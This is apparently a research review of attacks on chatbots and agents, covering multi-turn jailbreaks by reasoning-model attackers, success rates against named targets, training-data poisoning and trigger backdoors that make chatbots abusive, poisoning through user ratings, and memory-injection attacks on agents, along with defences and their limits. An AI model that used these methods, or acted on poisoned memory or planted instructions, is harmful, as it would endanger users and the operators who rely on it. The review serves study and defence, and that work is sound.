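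*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot study by an independent researcher, reports two more failures of this kind. The attacker was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on single adversarial messages. In trial runs of 30 turns, it began to lose track of its goal after about 15 turns and took on the target's polite, helpful tone. The researcher shortened the conversations to ten turns and added an instruction against such drift, but the attacker still refused to write a message three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the final count, a turn without an attack looks like successful resistance, so a low success rate can mean either a safe target or an incompetent attacker.

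### Results by target

For a target, a goal counts if at least one of the four attackers achieved it. The article by Hagendorff and colleagues states rates for seven of the nine targets in its text:

| Target | Goals achieved (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
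| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |

All seven targets faced the same attackers with the same goals, so the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet must come from the targets. Claude 4 Sonnet's results show that a developer in 2025 could make a chatbot that resisted this attack almost completely. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in 50.18% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in only 4.18%. Other targets answered with a disclaimer, for example that the content was fictional or for education. Grok 3 attached one to 60.29% of its replies, but a disclaimer does not stop a person from using the instructions that follow.

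The targets had only a generic one-line instruction to be helpful. Commercial operators often add a narrower system prompt or an output filter. Either could lower the rates, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. It also didn't measure toxic content, so Claude 4 Sonnet's 2.86% isn't evidence that the model would be equally hard to provoke into abuse.

### What the control experiments show

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls to find out what made the attack work. In one, they sent each of the 70 goals directly to the targets, without an attacker model, and got very little harmful content from any of them. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on three of the 70 goals (4.28%), compared with 90% in the main experiment. Grok 3 had the highest average harm score, at 0.557 out of 5.

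The attackers also had more chances to succeed than the direct requests did. A direct request had one chance, while in the main experiment each target gave 40 replies for every goal, ten to each attacker. Extra chances can raise the success rate a great deal even without persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same plain requests 100 times each, at an ordinary level of randomness, and their stricter judge found a harmful reply for 50% of the goals. In their main test, a single plain request had succeeded on none. Llama 2 is an old and small model, but the result suggests that the attackers' skill may not explain the whole gap between 4.28% and 90%.

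The other control addresses part of this problem by keeping the ten turns and changing the attacker. The researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and had it pursue a random subset of the goals. They chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the job. Only four of the 900 replies it drew (0.44%) reached the top score. The reasoning models in the main experiment drew top-scoring replies about five to eighteen times as often (2.31% to 7.89%), so ten turns of conversation are clearly not enough without a capable attacker. DeepSeek-R1's 90% success rate is not comparable with these figures because it counts goals achieved rather than single replies.

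Hagendorff and colleagues go too far in concluding that advanced reasoning is "essential" for high success rates. They tested only one non-reasoning model, on a small subset of goals, and its average harm score was 0.885, higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which was trained to reason. X-Teaming also had high success rates with attackers that were not reasoning models, although it needed a separate planner and a verifier. A more modest reading is that reasoning can replace those extra components. *SIRAJ* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, supports this reading. It used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning to attack three tool-using systems, and the reasoning version did better. Hagendorff and colleagues also expect attackers to keep improving as models do, which they call "alignment regression".

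The researchers also tested a defence by adding a fixed safety reminder to the end of every message to the target, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for or built up to harmful content. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten randomly chosen goals, five of 900 messages led to a top score. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.019 to 2.552, and the average over all replies fell from 1.844 to 0.855.

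The drop is large for such a simple measure, but an average peak of 2.552 is still well above zero, so many conversations presumably still produced something the judges considered partly harmful. The reminder might also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, which the researchers didn't measure. They also didn't let the attacker adjust to the reminder, and an attacker that knows about it may do better than the one they tested.

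### Does the attack require expertise?

The article's abstract describes jailbreaking with reasoning models as "an inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". The 2025 preprint made a stronger claim in its discussion, that the attack "demands no technical expertise". The journal version dropped that sentence and instead uses the phrases "minimal effort" and "low barrier".

The study's results support only part of the claim. A brief order was not enough, and the instructions that worked took much pretesting to develop. They explained how to conduct an attack over several turns and how to handle refusals, and they suggested persuasive strategies. When the researchers later classified the strategies in the attackers' messages, they found mostly the suggested ones, with "little additional creativity". So the prompt already contained a good deal of human knowledge about persuasion.

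The attackers' contribution was to apply general advice to 70 different goals and adjust it to each target's replies without further help. This still lowers the barrier to attacking chatbots, but mainly for people who have instructions written by someone else.

Attackers also need a model that will cooperate. Owiredu-Ashley found in preliminary tests that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and he trained a model for about ten hours on a data-centre graphics processor to get one that mostly complied. Others can skip this training by using open models whose refusals have been removed, and free software can run the whole attack loop. Franco (2026) used both in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Running such software takes some technical skill but no talent for persuasion.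 The expertise is still necessary, but one person can supply it to many others.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The researchers made one possible by setting the models' randomness to zero, but anyone repeating it has to ask them for the goals and the attacker's instructions. Published attack results generally seem reproducible. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that turns jailbreak papers into working software, reproduced 30 attacks and usually matched the success rates in the original papers. Those rates still aren't comparable with one another, as Zhang and colleagues' tests under equal conditions showed.

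The closest thing to a confirmation is *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool-using agents, which are language models that can operate software as well as write text. The researchers, from the Swiss university EPFL and partner institutions, built an automated attacker called STING, whose design resembles X-Teaming. A strategist model (Gemini 3 Pro) creates a harmless-seeming user persona and divides the harmful task into phases. An attacker model then works through the phases in conversation. One judge model checks for refusals, and another checks whether each phase is complete. STING tries up to ten plans of up to ten turns each and stops at the first full success.

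The test set had 176 prompts, but these are 44 harmful tasks in four versions each. The versions differ in detail and in whether they name the tools to use, so they are not 176 independent tests. The main measure is the AgentHarm score, which runs from 0 to 100% according to how many of a task's requirements the agent met, such as using the right tools in the right order. Handwritten rules do the grading, so the score depends less on a language model's opinion than most jailbreak figures do. The table gives the average score for one direct request and for the two automated attackers, with X-Teaming limited to five plans:

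| Target | One direct request | STING, ten plans | STING, five plans | X-Teaming, five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% | 57.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% | 47.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% | 29.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% | 28.0% | 2.2% |

STING roughly doubled the score on three of the five targets. The gain on Gemini 3 Flash was only five points, within the margin of error. As in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the table compares the best score from up to ten plans with the score from a single request.

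Against agents, X-Teaming did worse on every target than asking directly, although it had succeeded on more than 90% of goals with some ordinary chatbots. Its designers built it to draw out harmful text, but an attack on an agent has to get it to carry out actions. A high success rate against chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how the same attacker would do against an agent.

In STING's results, an attacker could complete its plan in conversation without the agent fully carrying out the harmful task. On prompts that didn't name the tools, the attacker completed all phases of a plan in 49.8% of cases with GPT-5.1, but the agent's average score was 31.4%. One reason is that some agents completed a phase using what they already knew instead of the tools. Judging errors are a less likely explanation, since human annotators checked several hundred of the judges' decisions and found that 98%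 to 99% of the positive ones were right.

To compare targets that all fail eventually, Talokar and colleagues also measured how soon they fail. Dis(s) is the share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded by the s-th plan, and they add up these shares over the ten plans:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

If an attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of prompts, the sum is 10 × 0.6 = 6 when every success comes on the first plan and 0.6 when every success comes on the tenth. An ordinary success rate would be 60% in both cases, although the attacker has to do far more work in the second. On this measure too, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant of the five and Qwen3-Next the least.

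STING also gives a better idea of how much a safety reminder reduces performance on harmless tasks. When Talokar and colleagues put a safety instruction in the system prompt of Qwen3-Next, the harmful score fell by 37.3% on average across seven languages, while the score on harmless tasks fell by 5.8%. Hagendorff and colleagues tested a different instruction, but the two results are consistent. Two ready-made filters reduced the harmful score less. One that looks for jailbreak attempts in the user's messages cut it by 3.8% in English, and a moderation service that also checks replies cut it by about 10% across the languages. The language of the attack made no consistent difference.

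The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering makes a target safer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 12.5% to 14.5% lower on harmful tasks than the version without reasoning. GPT-5.1 was also safer with reasoning, but a medium amount worked slightly better than a high one. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a study of a different multi-turn attack, lists earlier findings on both sides and suggests that reasoning may help against general attacks but hurt against attacks that exploit the reasoning itself.

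### Models released in 2026

Most of the chatbots in these experiments are no longer the best their developers offer. Researchers have run only small tests of the kind of conversation that Hagendorff and colleagues studied against newer models. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, trying each of five goals once against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four succeeded, two of them against Claude. With so few conversations, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%, and the results cannot reliably rank the three models.

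Three of the four successes came in the first round and the fourth in the second. In the other conversations, the scores stayed flat or fell as the attacker kept trying, so there was no sign that persistence helped. That differs from the steady rise that Perez and colleagues saw in 2022. But this attacker had learned only from single messages and was poor at sustaining a conversation, so the targets may not have faced a good multi-turn attack.

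Franco's study is far larger and includes models released as late as September 2026, though its attackers work on one message at a time and don't build up a conversation with the target. It tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful goals. A success counted only if at least four of five judges, all from different companies, agreed. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with one attempt per goal for the tree search and the single persuasive message:

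| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (an attacker model develops several versions of a message and drops the weak ones) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive message, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Most attacks failed, but an attacker that revised its messages did much better than fixed disguises, which now rarely work. PAIR covered only some of the goals. About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models worked at the first step, which fits the early successes in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot.

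Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5, partly because Fable 5 often gave no answer. Fable 5 returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful, to 43.9% of the attempts with the tree search and the single persuasive message. Among the attempts that got an answer, the tree search succeeded on 9.74% against Fable 5 and 12.07% against Fable 5.1. The single persuasive message still succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1, at 9.50% compared with 0.69%. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of that gap.

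These rates are lower than 97.14% but not directly comparable with it, because the two studies count different things. Franco ran each attack once per goal against one target and set a strict rule for agreement among five judges. The combined rate for the tree search and the persuasive message on Opus 4.8 would have been 10.39% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 1.37% if all five had been required to agree. Nobody has checked the verdicts against human ratings on a large scale. The study also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot, which would probably lower the rates further.

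It is still unknown how often a capable reasoning model would succeed in attacking the newest chatbots over a ten-turn conversation. Larger comparisons across companies don't yet measure this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, but its tests don't use an attacker that adapts over several steps.

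Franco's results include toxic content, which the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues left out. In the category that covers insults, hate speech and discrimination, the tree search succeeded on 8.0% of goals against Opus 4.8, 8.2% against Fable 5 and 13.9% against Fable 5.1. Both Fable models' rates were well above their averages across all categories. On insulting or harassing speech alone, the tree search and the single persuasive message together succeeded 27.4% of the time against Fable 5.1. The goals are requests, so most of these replies are presumably insults that the attacker requested, not abuse directed at the chatbot's user.

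## Can attackers make a chatbot toxic towards its other users?

At least in the laboratory, attackers can make a small chatbot toxic towards other users if it learns from its conversations. In 2023, Weeks and colleagues used automated agents to poison the training data of two such chatbots. When 30% of the conversations contained the agents' toxic messages, one chatbot gave toxic replies to 21.98% of harmless inputs and the other to 7.60%. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a current commercial chatbot. The risk today depends on what providers do with their users' conversations, and on newer attacks that work through user ratings or an assistant's stored memory.

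### Why one side of the conversation is enough

Operators use dialog-based learning because saved conversations cost much less than paying people to write new dialogues. Weeks and colleagues cut each saved conversation into pairs. A pair has a context c, made up of the last three messages, and a response, made up of tokens w1 to wn. Training adjusts the chatbot M to raise

log M(w1 | c) + log M(w2 | c, w1) + … + log M(wn | c, w1, …, wn−1)

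This sum is the logarithm of the probability that M writes exactly this response in this context. The chatbot learns to write whatever came next in the saved conversation.

The researchers trained the chatbot only on pairs in which a user wrote the response, because a chatbot that trains on its own output reinforces its own mistakes. This precaution is sensible when users are honest, but it also means that a dishonest user's messages go into training as examples to imitate, while the chatbot's polite answers appear only as context. The attacker doesn't have to get the chatbot to say anything toxic, so in principle even a chatbot that resisted every jailbreak could learn to be abusive this way.

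The attacker's messages can teach the chatbot to give toxic responses in both harmless and toxic contexts. An insult that follows a harmless remark is an example of a toxic response to a harmless context. After several insults in the same conversation, the context is toxic too, and the chatbot learns to be abusive when users are abusive.

### The 2023 experiment

One target, DD-BART, had 140 million parameters. The researchers built it by fine-tuning the language model BART on about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other target was a compressed version of BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot that Facebook had trained on dialogues selected to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

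The ordinary users were also chatbots, since experiments with people would have been expensive and ethically questionable. DD-BART talked to a larger BlenderBot, and the smaller BlenderBot talked to a second copy of itself. Each target had 24,000 ten-turn conversations. Users wrote half of the turns, which gave 120,000 training pairs per target. Each result is an average over five versions of the target, each trained on a random half of the pairs.

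A malicious agent joined some of the conversations and made every one of its messages toxic. The researchers compared three sources for these messages:

- **A dataset.** The agent drew at random from 1,351 abusive tweets and ignored what the chatbot had said.
- **A trained toxic chatbot.** This was BART again, fine-tuned on 249,000 toxic exchanges from Reddit. Even after that, it answered harmless messages with toxic ones only 40% of the time, so the researchers generated several candidates and used the most toxic.
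- **An instructed model.** GPT-J, a general-purpose model with 6 billion parameters, received an instruction and one example. It needed no training, and the researchers found it surprisingly easy to set up. They filtered its output for toxicity too.

They then gave each retrained chatbot 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 toxic ones. The toxic inputs came from Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had received a toxic answer, which gave the attack its best chance. These are the response toxicity rates for clean inputs at each injection rate:

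| Target | Source of toxic messages | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART | Dataset | 0% | 0.08% | 0.58% | 1.52% |
| DD-BART | Trained toxic chatbot | 0% | 0.12% | 3.42% | 21.98% |
| DD-BART | Instructed model | 0% | 0.06% | 1.30% | 1.96% |
| BlenderBot | Dataset | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.28% | 0.56% |
| BlenderBot | Trained toxic chatbot | 0.04% | 0.20% | 2.66% | 7.60% |
| BlenderBot | Instructed model | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.62% | 1.92% |

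For toxic inputs, the rates were much higher:

| Target | Source of toxic messages | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART | Dataset | 0.64% | 13.78% | 27.94% | 38.16% |
| DD-BART | Trained toxic chatbot | 0.64% | 9.58% | 37.80% | 60.52% |
| DD-BART | Instructed model | 0.64% | 13.60% | 17.58% | 31.34% |
| BlenderBot | Dataset | 0.58% | 4.62% | 24.90% | 36.94% |
| BlenderBot | Trained toxic chatbot | 0.58% | 4.64% | 24.38% | 40.06% |
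| BlenderBot | Instructed model | 0.58% | 4.74% | 31.78% | 43.22% |

A light attack mostly affects people who are rude to the chatbot, or who share a forum thread with somebody who is. At an injection rate of 1%, no source raised the rate of toxic replies to clean inputs above 0.20%, but DD-BART gave toxic replies to up to 13.78% of toxic inputs. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences by largely the same team, says that making 1% of samples toxic is enough to inject toxicity. The 2023 figures support this for toxic inputs but hardly at all for clean ones.

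At 30%, polite users would notice as well. If replies were independent, someone who sent five harmless messages would have a 71% chance of getting at least one toxic reply from DD-BART and a 33% chance from BlenderBot. But an attacker would have to get into nearly a third of the training conversations. That is conceivable for a small forum chatbot but very hard for a service with millions of users, unless the number of toxic samples matters more than their share.

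### Do language models inject more toxicity?

Weeks and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models inject more toxicity than random messages from a dataset. This holds for the chatbot they trained to do this, at least when the attack is heavy. That chatbot had the highest toxicity rate, or tied for it, in eight of the twelve comparisons in their tables. On DD-BART's clean inputs at 30%, its rate was about 14 times the dataset's.

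The instructed model's results were weaker. It did best of the three on BlenderBot's toxic inputs, but on DD-BART's it did clearly worse than the tweets at injection rates of both 10% and 30%. On DD-BART's clean inputs at 30%, it did only slightly better than the tweets (1.96% compared with 1.52%). Even the trained chatbot had no advantage over the tweets on toxic inputs when the injection rate was low. At 5%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 24.26% of toxic inputs when attacked with the tweets and 20.74% when attacked with the trained chatbot's messages.

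The researchers think that a chatbot's insults are easier to learn because they fit the conversation. This is plausible, but the sources also differed in other ways. The classifier that scored the poisoned chatbots had also picked the trained chatbot's training examples and its most toxic candidates, but it was not applied to the tweets. It missed about a third of toxic replies, and may have missed a larger share of the abuse learned from the tweets. The trained chatbot had also learned from Reddit, where the toxic test inputs came from.

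These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole gap on clean inputs, because the instructed model's messages went through a similar toxicity filter and it still reached only 1.96% on DD-BART. Training the attacker for the task therefore seems to have mattered more than just using a language model. However, GPT-J is old and small by current standards, and a newer model might write more fitting abuse if it didn't refuse.

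### Toxicity that waits for a trigger

A chatbot retrained with a backdoor behaves normally until somebody writes the trigger, a word the attacker chose. In an open forum, the attacker can write the trigger and expose everyone in the thread to toxic replies.

Weeks and colleagues used the trained toxic chatbot for this attack, along with a version trained on fewer examples that repeated itself more. These are the response toxicity rates for harmless inputs that contained the trigger:

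| Target | Toxic messages | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART | Varied | 0.10% | 48.80% | 74.82% | 89.62% |
| DD-BART | Repetitive | 0.38% | 68.34% | 81.56% | 97.02% |
| BlenderBot | Varied | 0.34% | 8.06% | 6.48% | 2.18% |
| BlenderBot | Repetitive | 7.44% | 28.40% | 70.58% | 99.50% |

A backdoor takes far fewer poisoned conversations than general toxicity does. At an injection rate of 5%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to about half of the inputs with the trigger, while the general attack with the same toxic chatbot produced toxic replies to 0.58% of clean inputs. A backdoor is also harder to notice, because an operator who tested the retrained chatbot with ordinary messages would probably find little wrong with it. Without the trigger, toxic replies stayed below 1% in most settings and reached 4.84% at worst, on DD-BART at an injection rate of 40%. Automatic measures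 of conversation quality showed no significant drop.

Chatbots are still harder to poison in this way than text classifiers. In earlier work on classifiers, backdoors succeeded over 99% of the time at an injection rate of 10%.

BlenderBot resisted the varied messages almost completely, and adding more of them didn't help the attacker. The researchers attribute this resistance to the dialogues Facebook had selected to train it. But BlenderBot learned the backdoor very well from repetitive messages. These are easier to detect, because an operator can search the training data for near-duplicates.

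The explanation is uncertain because the two targets were also retrained differently. DD-BART updated its parameters after every 8 pairs and BlenderBot after every 128, so DD-BART went through 16 times as many updates, although BlenderBot's learning rate was seven times as high. BlenderBot's simulated users were also copies of itself, so its ordinary training data must have resembled what it would have said anyway. Testing whether empathetic dialogues protect a chatbot would require training the same model with and without them.

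### Filters and an attacker who expects them

Weeks and colleagues tested existing defences against messages from their toxic chatbots, at an injection rate of 30%. A training filter deletes pairs with toxic responses before the chatbot learns from them. A two-stage filter also checks replies before the chatbot sends them. The chatbot drafts 20 candidates and discards the toxic ones, or sends the least toxic if all 20 are toxic. ATCON keeps the toxic pairs but labels every response as toxic or clean, then prompts the trained chatbot for clean ones.

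The researchers ran each test with an ordinary attacker and with an adaptive attacker, who knows of a defence and changes the attack to suit. The adaptive attacker altered its messages to get past toxicity classifiers, without any access to the operator's own. The table gives the response toxicity rates for toxic inputs:

| Defence | DD-BART, ordinary attacker | DD-BART, adaptive attacker | BlenderBot, ordinary attacker | BlenderBot, adaptive attacker |
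|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Training filter, researchers' classifier | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
| Training filter, Perspective API | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
| ATCON | 6.62% | 33.52% | 2.06% | 16.44% |
| Two-stage filter | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |

The adaptive attacker more than tripled DD-BART's rate of toxic replies under the two-stage filter and raised BlenderBot's 13-fold, but the filter still removed most of the toxicity. It did even better on clean inputs, where the adaptive attacker raised the rate to 1.70% for DD-BART and 0.98% for BlenderBot. Users who were polite to the chatbot would still have been fairly well protected.

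The results against the ordinary attacker look better than they should because the same classifier helped select the attacker's messages, filtered the training data, checked the candidate replies and scored the outcome. The judge therefore missed any toxic reply that the two-stage filter had missed, and the 5.42% counts only the inputs for which the classifier labelled all 20 candidates toxic. For the adaptive attacker, the researchers retrained the judge on altered messages, which raised the share of toxic replies it detected from 65.9% to 73.0%. This better detection may explain a small part of the increase in measured toxicity.

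A real operator would also not know what kind of abuse to expect. When the researchers trained a filter on insults alone, the share of toxic messages it caught in DD-BART's training data fell from 96.67% to 70.05%. Perspective API caught only 17.3% at its recommended threshold, so the researchers lowered the threshold for the tests in the table.

Backdoors were easier to stop, because a filter only has to catch enough toxic messages to break their link with the trigger. Against the ordinary attacker, every defence kept the rate of toxic replies to trigger inputs below 1%. The adaptive attacker did much better on DD-BART, where the rate ranged from 13.38% under the two-stage filter to 47.46% under ATCON. On BlenderBot the rate never exceeded 3.34%, because few of the attacker's altered messages got past the filter.

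### What the experiment leaves open

The simulated users were polite and similar to one another, while real users include people who swear at chatbots with no plan to attack them. Weeks and colleagues say they don't know how this affected the attacks. They also didn't model user accounts. An operator could limit how much each account contributes to training, or exclude accounts that are abusive in every message, and either measure would make a 30% injection rate much harder to reach. The researchers also left out a filter that selects the better responses for training, which is a normal part of dialog-based learning.

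The bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply to commercial chatbots. Both models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and neither had been trained to refuse harmful requests, as commercial chatbots are. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT because they couldn't retrain it. A model with strong safety training might need more poisoned data before it became abusive, or the retraining might undo its safety training. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining, so it doesn't show whether the toxicity would grow or fade over later rounds.

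### Which providers train on user chats today

Training on users' conversations is now common. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not.

OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is the default on free, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI excludes temporary chats, and it doesn't train on data from business customers unless they agree.

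An attacker with a free account can therefore write text that may end up in a training set. But the companies don't explain in their policies how they train on it. The 2023 attack depended on the chatbot learning to imitate its users' messages. A provider could ensure that users' insults never serve as examples to imitate by training on the chatbot's own replies instead, keeping only the replies that users liked, or using conversations mainly to find topics on which the chatbot does badly.

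The attack would best suit chatbots that are meant to talk like their users, such as those on forums or in companion apps. Weeks and colleagues mention Replika, a companion app with over 10 million downloads on Google's app store, which trained on users' conversations to make its replies more personal. Microsoft's Tay also learned from its users.

### Poisoning through ratings

Users influence training more directly when they rate a reply. If a user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could misuse such ratings.

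Their attacker chooses the prompt x and the rating, but the model writes the reply y. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the unwanted reply some of the time, and then rates it up and the proper reply down. The main training method in the study, KTO, works with a score for each reply:

score(x, y) = log [M_new(y | x) / M_old(y | x)]

The score is positive if the retrained model is more likely to write y than the old one. Training raises the score for replies that users liked and lowers it for those they disliked. Although the ratings are of replies to the attacker's unusual prompts, training on them can also change how the model answers ordinary questions.

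The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies that simulated a log of user feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. Before the attack, Zephyr chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. That rate was still 73% with only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones.

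The false facts mostly disappeared when Zephyr answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it reverted to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. By contrast, Zephyr wrote the insecure version of computer code in 60% of open-ended tasks after the standard attack with 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

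The training method also matters. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the attack produced the false choice in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but 11% is well below KTO's 51%. They worked only with open models, so they couldn't test any safeguards that commercial providers may have.

Hillel and colleagues did not try to make a model toxic. To do so, an attacker would have to elicit toxic replies and then give them a thumbs up, which would turn a private jailbreak into an attack on other users. Models have seen plenty of abuse in their training data, so toxicity may be more like insecure code, which they have also seen, than like an invented animal. But a classifier can easily spot a toxic reply with a thumbs up, whereas insecure code looks much like any other code. It is not known whether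 the abuse would spread from the attacker's prompts to ordinary conversations.

### Poisoning an assistant's memory

An attack can also persist beyond a conversation without retraining, through the assistant's memory. Many assistants save facts or past tasks, search them when a new request comes in and add the most relevant records to the model's input. In the earlier notation, part of H then comes from other conversations. The damage persists, as in injection, although the model's parameters stay the same, as in elicitation.

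Text planted in a chatbot's memory can affect everyone who shares that memory. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents, describes workplace assistants that save facts from a team's messages in a shared memory. One member or one hijacked account can then influence the replies to everyone else. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker has to plant the text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email.

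Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied attacks on memory shared between users. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries, which lead the agent to save misleading records. The agent later retrieves these records when somebody else asks a similar question. In a hospital system, for example, a question about one patient could return another patient's data. The researchers tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later test questions triggered the attacker's false reasoning, with a range of 57.0% to 98.9% across set-ups.

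The attack requires a memory that all users share. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of such sharing, but OpenAI describes it as a control for training. The setting therefore isn't evidence that one ChatGPT user's saved memories appear in another user's conversations.

The success rates may also depend on the memory being nearly empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent and at first got similar results, with 62% success on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on a small Llama model. They then put six legitimate records into the memory before the attack, two of them about the patient in question. Success fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

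This was a small study, with one pair of patients and one test question. Its attacker sent two malicious queries, while the medical and shopping attacks by Dong and colleagues used 15. Dong and colleagues also mixed in ordinary queries, none of them about the victim. When they increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database but hardly changed on another or in the shopping task. Correct records about the same person or product seem to protect an agent better than a large memory of unrelated ones, though nobody has tested this on a system with years of real use.

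Separate memories limit the damage to one user at a time. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked personal assistants that read their owner's email. The attacker never talks to the assistant and only sends the owner a harmless-looking message. Across five agents, about 98% of the attempts got the hidden content into memory, and about 60% later changed what the assistant did. In one scenario, the assistant saves a false address for a colleague and then sends the owner's mail there.

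Other recent work suggests that the weakness is widespread. In a different paper called *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted between 54.67% and 66.87% of responses towards the attacker's goal across ten agents without defences. Cleaning the memory lowered the overall rate to 27.27%. Poison that arrived through other agents or through tools did more damage than poison in a user's own messages. In *InjecMEM* (2026), a single interaction was enough to steer later responses. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison, so developers can't easily design agents that avoid the problem.

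The memory attacks by Dong and colleagues, Sunil and colleagues and Torres and colleagues were meant to cause wrong records, wrong purchases, leaked information and similar harms, not abuse. Someone could try to make a team's assistant insult a colleague by planting instructions in the team's shared memory. But the model would still have its safety training when it replied, and the operator could delete the record once someone complained. By contrast, a successful attack on the training data puts the toxicity in the model's parameters, so the operator would have to restore an older version or retrain the chatbot.

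## Does a more capable model make a better attacker?

More capable models generally make better attackers, at least without special training for the task. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) compared more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. An attacker's success rose with its general ability and dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. However, special training can turn a small model into a strong attacker, and heavy safety training can protect a weak target from a much stronger model.

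### How the comparison worked

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as attackers. The 29 targets were the same models plus closed ones such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject categories, including law, psychology and physics. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing earns about 0.11. The exam doesn't test attack or defence, so its scores are only a proxy for skill at either.

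A model's safety training can hide how well it could attack other models, as Chao and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5. Panfilov and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned every attacker to stop refusing requests. The fine-tuning changed no attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 0.04.

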